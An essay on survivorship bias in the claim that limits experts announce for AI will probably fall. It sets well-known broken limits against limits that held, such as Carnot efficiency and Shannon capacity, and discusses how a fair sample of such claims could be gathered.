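A simple argument from the history of microscopes is that experts were wrong that microscopes had reached a limit, so the limits experts now announce for AI will probably fall too.

People who argue this way usually take their examples from physics and flight. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) quotes two well-known versions, by the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was running one by the end of 1942. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but he flew two years later. Ord concludes only that such denials are a reason to doubt a technology but not to "bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky expects no unmistakable sign of human-level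 AI before somebody has built it.

Others make the opposite argument, using bold predictions that failed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists dramatic claims about technology from earlier in Yudkowsky's career that its author considers overconfident. The author admits that the list is "cherry-picked". The examples of broken limits are probably cherry-picked too, because the people who chose them already knew how each case turned out.

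### Which stories people retell

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that some process has left in view. Suppose experts have announced 100 limits and engineers have broken 10 of them. Broken limits make good stories, so suppose also that people retell 9 of those 10, but only 9 of the 90 that held. Someone who learns history from these stories will think that half of all announced limits get broken, when the true share is a tenth.

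More generally, if a share b of limits has fallen and people are k times as likely to retell those, the odds that a story is about a broken limit are

k × b/(1 − b).

If a broken limit is k times as likely to be written about as one that held, and half the stories are about broken limits, then the true share of limits that were broken is 1/(1 + k). That is 25 per cent when k is 3, 10 per cent when k is 9 and 1 per cent when k is 99. Nobody seems to have measured k, but it is easy to believe that it is large, because a list of things that experts rightly called impossible would be duller to read. Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* includes the philosopher Auguste Comte, who said that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, a few decades before astronomers did so from the colours of starlight. Scientific American's *Use It Better* collects the worst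 technology predictions of all time and warns that forecasters look especially foolish when they call something impossible.

Aird argues that finding four failed forecasts by looking for them is weak evidence about how often experts are wrong, because it is almost as likely if they are right 99 per cent of the time as if they are right 1 per cent of the time. If there are 1,000 forecasts to search and only 1 per cent are wrong, there is still a 99 per cent chance that at least four of them failed. Drawing four forecasts at random and finding that all of them failed would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is 96 per cent if experts are wrong 99 per cent of the time, and one in 100 million if they are right 99 per cent of the time.

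Aird also doubts that these cases were clear failures. Rutherford's remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard and helped prompt him to think of the chain reaction. This is a weak objection, as one reader pointed out, because Rutherford still failed to foresee the discovery. Asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent, so the fact that the event happened doesn't show that his estimate was wrong. The evidence for Wright's prediction is his own recollection in 1908.

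In another reply to *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for how often important advances come as a surprise. If history contains only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes took nearly everyone by surprise, then the rate is at least 2 per cent. That is correct, but 2 per cent is far too low to support the claim that a given limit "will probably fall".

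Abbe's limit is also a hand-picked case. It is famous partly because people got past it, and three of them shared a Nobel Prize for doing so. Microscopists have found at least seven ways around it, but it is still only one limit. Adding Scherzer's theorem and Breedlove and Trammell's argument makes three, which is a small sample and not a random one.

### Limits that held

Some limits missing from these lists are older than Abbe's. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Physicists did not formulate the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy's experts were right without a theory behind their opinion.

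In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of an engine that runs on heat depends on temperature. In modern form, the most it can achieve is

1 − T_c/T_h,

where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 °C (873 K) and surroundings at 27 °C (300 K), the limit is 66 per cent. The best coal-fired power stations run at about that steam temperature and reach a little under 50 per cent. A fuel cell escapes the formula because it makes electricity without turning the fuel's energy into heat first, but it still has to obey the second law of thermodynamics, from which the formula follows.

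No one has sent anything faster than light either, although the protons in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva come within about 3 metres per second of its speed. In 2011 a group of physicists reported neutrinos that had covered 730 km about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The cause was mainly a badly connected cable, but the report made headlines around the world, while ordinary experiments that agree with the limit do not.

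A more useful comparison comes from communications, where one limit held and another on the same task did not. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a capacity, a highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably. For a channel of bandwidth W, with signal power S and noise power N of the simplest random kind, the rate R must satisfy

R < W log₂(1 + S/N).

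Shannon also proved that codes can come arbitrarily close to this rate, but he did not show how to build practical ones. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes the half-century it took to build them. The table compares the signal power several schemes needed with Shannon's minimum for the same data rate, at an error rate of about one bit in 100,000 (one in a million for the last scheme).

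| Scheme | Power relative to Shannon's minimum |
|---|---|
| No coding | 6.0 |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 1.17 |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001 | 1.01 |

No code has beaten the Shannon limit, the maximum rate at which a channel can carry data reliably. Telephone modems stayed within it even when they jumped from 33,600 bits per second to as much as 56,000 in the late 1990s. The faster modems used the digital lines that telephone companies had already installed, which gave them a channel with a higher capacity.

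The cutoff rate was the limit that did not hold. In the 1960s engineers decoded some messages by sequential decoding, which follows one guess at the message through a branching tree of possibilities and backs up when the guess fits the received signal badly. The cutoff rate is the data rate above which the average amount of backing up becomes impractically large. In *On the Origin of Polar Coding*, Arıkan (2015) calls this limit "fragile" because engineers can raise it by arranging the decoding differently.

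James Massey found a simple example. Suppose a channel carries one of four symbols at a time and loses half of them at random. Its capacity is 1 bit per symbol. If ε is the share of symbols lost, the cutoff rate is

log₂[4/(1 + 3ε)] = 0.68 bits per symbol.

Now label the four symbols 00, 01, 10 and 11, and give the first and second digits to separate decoders. Each digit stream has a cutoff rate of log₂[2/(1 + ε)], so the total is

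2 log₂[2/(1 + ε)] = 0.83 bits per symbol.

The channel is unchanged and the decoders still work sequentially, but together they can handle more data. Arıkan spent years on this puzzle and developed polar coding, which raises the cutoff rate to the channel's capacity but not beyond it.

### Limits with a condition in the wording

In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell with a single junction, the boundary inside the cell where light produces a voltage. The limit is about 33 per cent in ordinary sunlight, because photons below a certain energy pass through the cell and those above it lose their extra energy as heat. A stack of junctions, each suited to a different part of the spectrum, wastes less energy, and in 2022 a cell with three junctions reached 39.5 per cent.

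Whether this limit counts as broken depends on its wording. The claim that no solar cell can use more than a third of sunlight is false, but it is still true of single-junction cells under Shockley and Queisser's assumptions. Popular accounts tend to leave out the single-junction condition, which turns a correct result into a claim that someone can disprove. Anyone counting broken limits could change the total considerably by choosing one wording over the other.

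### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would have to start from claims written down before the outcome was known. A researcher could collect every claim that something was impossible from certain journals between 1950 and 1970, and only then look up what happened. Memory is a poor substitute for such records. Costello and Forney describe a 1971 workshop in Florida where Ned Weldon gave what colleagues later called the "coding is dead" talk. No written record of the workshop seems to survive. People remember the talk because coding went on to flourish, and they would probably have forgotten it if he had been right.

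The researcher would then sort the claims by their basis, counting at least theorems, extrapolated trends and expert opinions separately. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) similarly separates doubts about progress that rest on a proof from other doubts. In coding, Shannon's theorem stood while expert opinion failed twice, the second time in 1993, when many researchers assumed that the inventors of turbo codes had made a factor-of-two error. A single rate for all "declared limits" would therefore describe neither theorems nor expert opinions.

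It is hard to write a fixed rule for when a limit counts as broken. Costello and Forney suggest that Weldon meant only algebraic coding, which had reached diminishing returns. If so, he was roughly right. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* discusses a similar dispute, in which Luu accused another writer of scoring the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions too generously. *Futuristic Physicists?* has the advantage of having recorded physicists' opinions about future technologies in advance, but one item is about common robots that both converse intelligently and do housework. Machines now converse intelligently but seldom do housework, so the score depends on whether a half-correct prediction counts.

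The sample also needs a time horizon, because a limit that has held for 5 years has passed a much easier test than one that has held for 150. A survey with a 50-year horizon would have listed Abbe's limit as unbroken, since the electron microscope took 60 years to surpass it. Hossenfelder argues that nobody can ever settle what is ultimately possible in physics. If so, a survey can report only how many limits were broken within a stated time.

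Even a well-designed survey might include too few theorems to estimate precisely how often they are broken. If 10 of 100 claimed limits had been broken, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 5 to 18 per cent. If only 20 of the 100 were theorems and 2 of those had been broken, the interval for theorems would run from about 1 to 32 per cent.

No well-known study seems to have done this for claimed limits. Kokotajlo suggested using a project by the research group AI Impacts that looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. The project did not select for cases that embarrassed experts, so it would be a less biased source of surprises. But it selected advances that happened, so limits that held would not appear in it. *Futurism's Track Record* asks whether anyone would like to write a doctoral thesis on how well past forecasts have done, and raises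 the question of how to score forecasts about technologies not yet shown to be possible or impossible.

Philosophers of science have more experience with this problem. The pessimistic induction, an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, holds that many successful past theories proved false, so today's will too. Critics objected that its supporters had hand-picked the discarded theories, and some have since drawn random samples from scientific reference books. Limits could be sampled the same way, although reference books are biased towards whatever seemed worth recording.

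### Promises that never came

Experts also make the opposite mistake of expecting breakthroughs too soon, and people forget many of those cases too. Gizmodo revisited breakthroughs that had looked close around 2005. A company that planned to make hydrogen fuel from sunlight had changed its name and seemed to survive only as an empty website. Researchers were still working on a drug to make heart cells divide. Superlens builders hoped to watch molecules in living cells, and few people outside optics remember that.

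Forgetting these promises makes technical progress look more dependable than it was, as does retelling the stories of broken limits. In AI, though, critics still bring up some of the failures. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, announced in 1967 that the problem of AI would be solved within a generation. People will expect too little from AI if they hear mostly about Minsky, and too much if they hear mostly about Rutherford. A fair sample must therefore include both promises and denials, under the same rules.

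### What a single example can prove

The microscopy cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often limits fall. But a single example is enough to show that a valid proof of a limit can leave a way around it. Scherzer's theorem is such an example, because its proof is correct and aberration-corrected electron microscopes exist.

Quantum mechanics has a similar case. In 1932 John von Neumann published what most physicists took as a proof that no theory of "hidden variables", unseen properties that fix the result of each measurement, could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. David Bohm published such a theory in 1952. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts that John Bell began the paper containing his own theorem by explaining why the earlier proofs fell far short of ruling out hidden variables. Von Neumann had assumed a rule about averages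 that hidden variables need not obey.

Bell then proved a narrower limit, which has held since 1964. It rules out hidden variables only if a measurement in one place cannot instantly affect the result in another, a condition that Bohm's theory does not meet.

Like Dardashti, *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) treats impossibility proofs as guides to what to try. It discusses Haag's theorem, which seems to rule out the standard way of describing interacting particles. Physicists' usual calculations work anyway because at some point they violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

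A single example, Shannon's capacity, also proves that some limits hold. Shannon's proof covers every possible code for a given channel, while the cutoff rate came from an analysis of one way of decoding. A careful reader could have noticed this difference in the 1960s, without hindsight.
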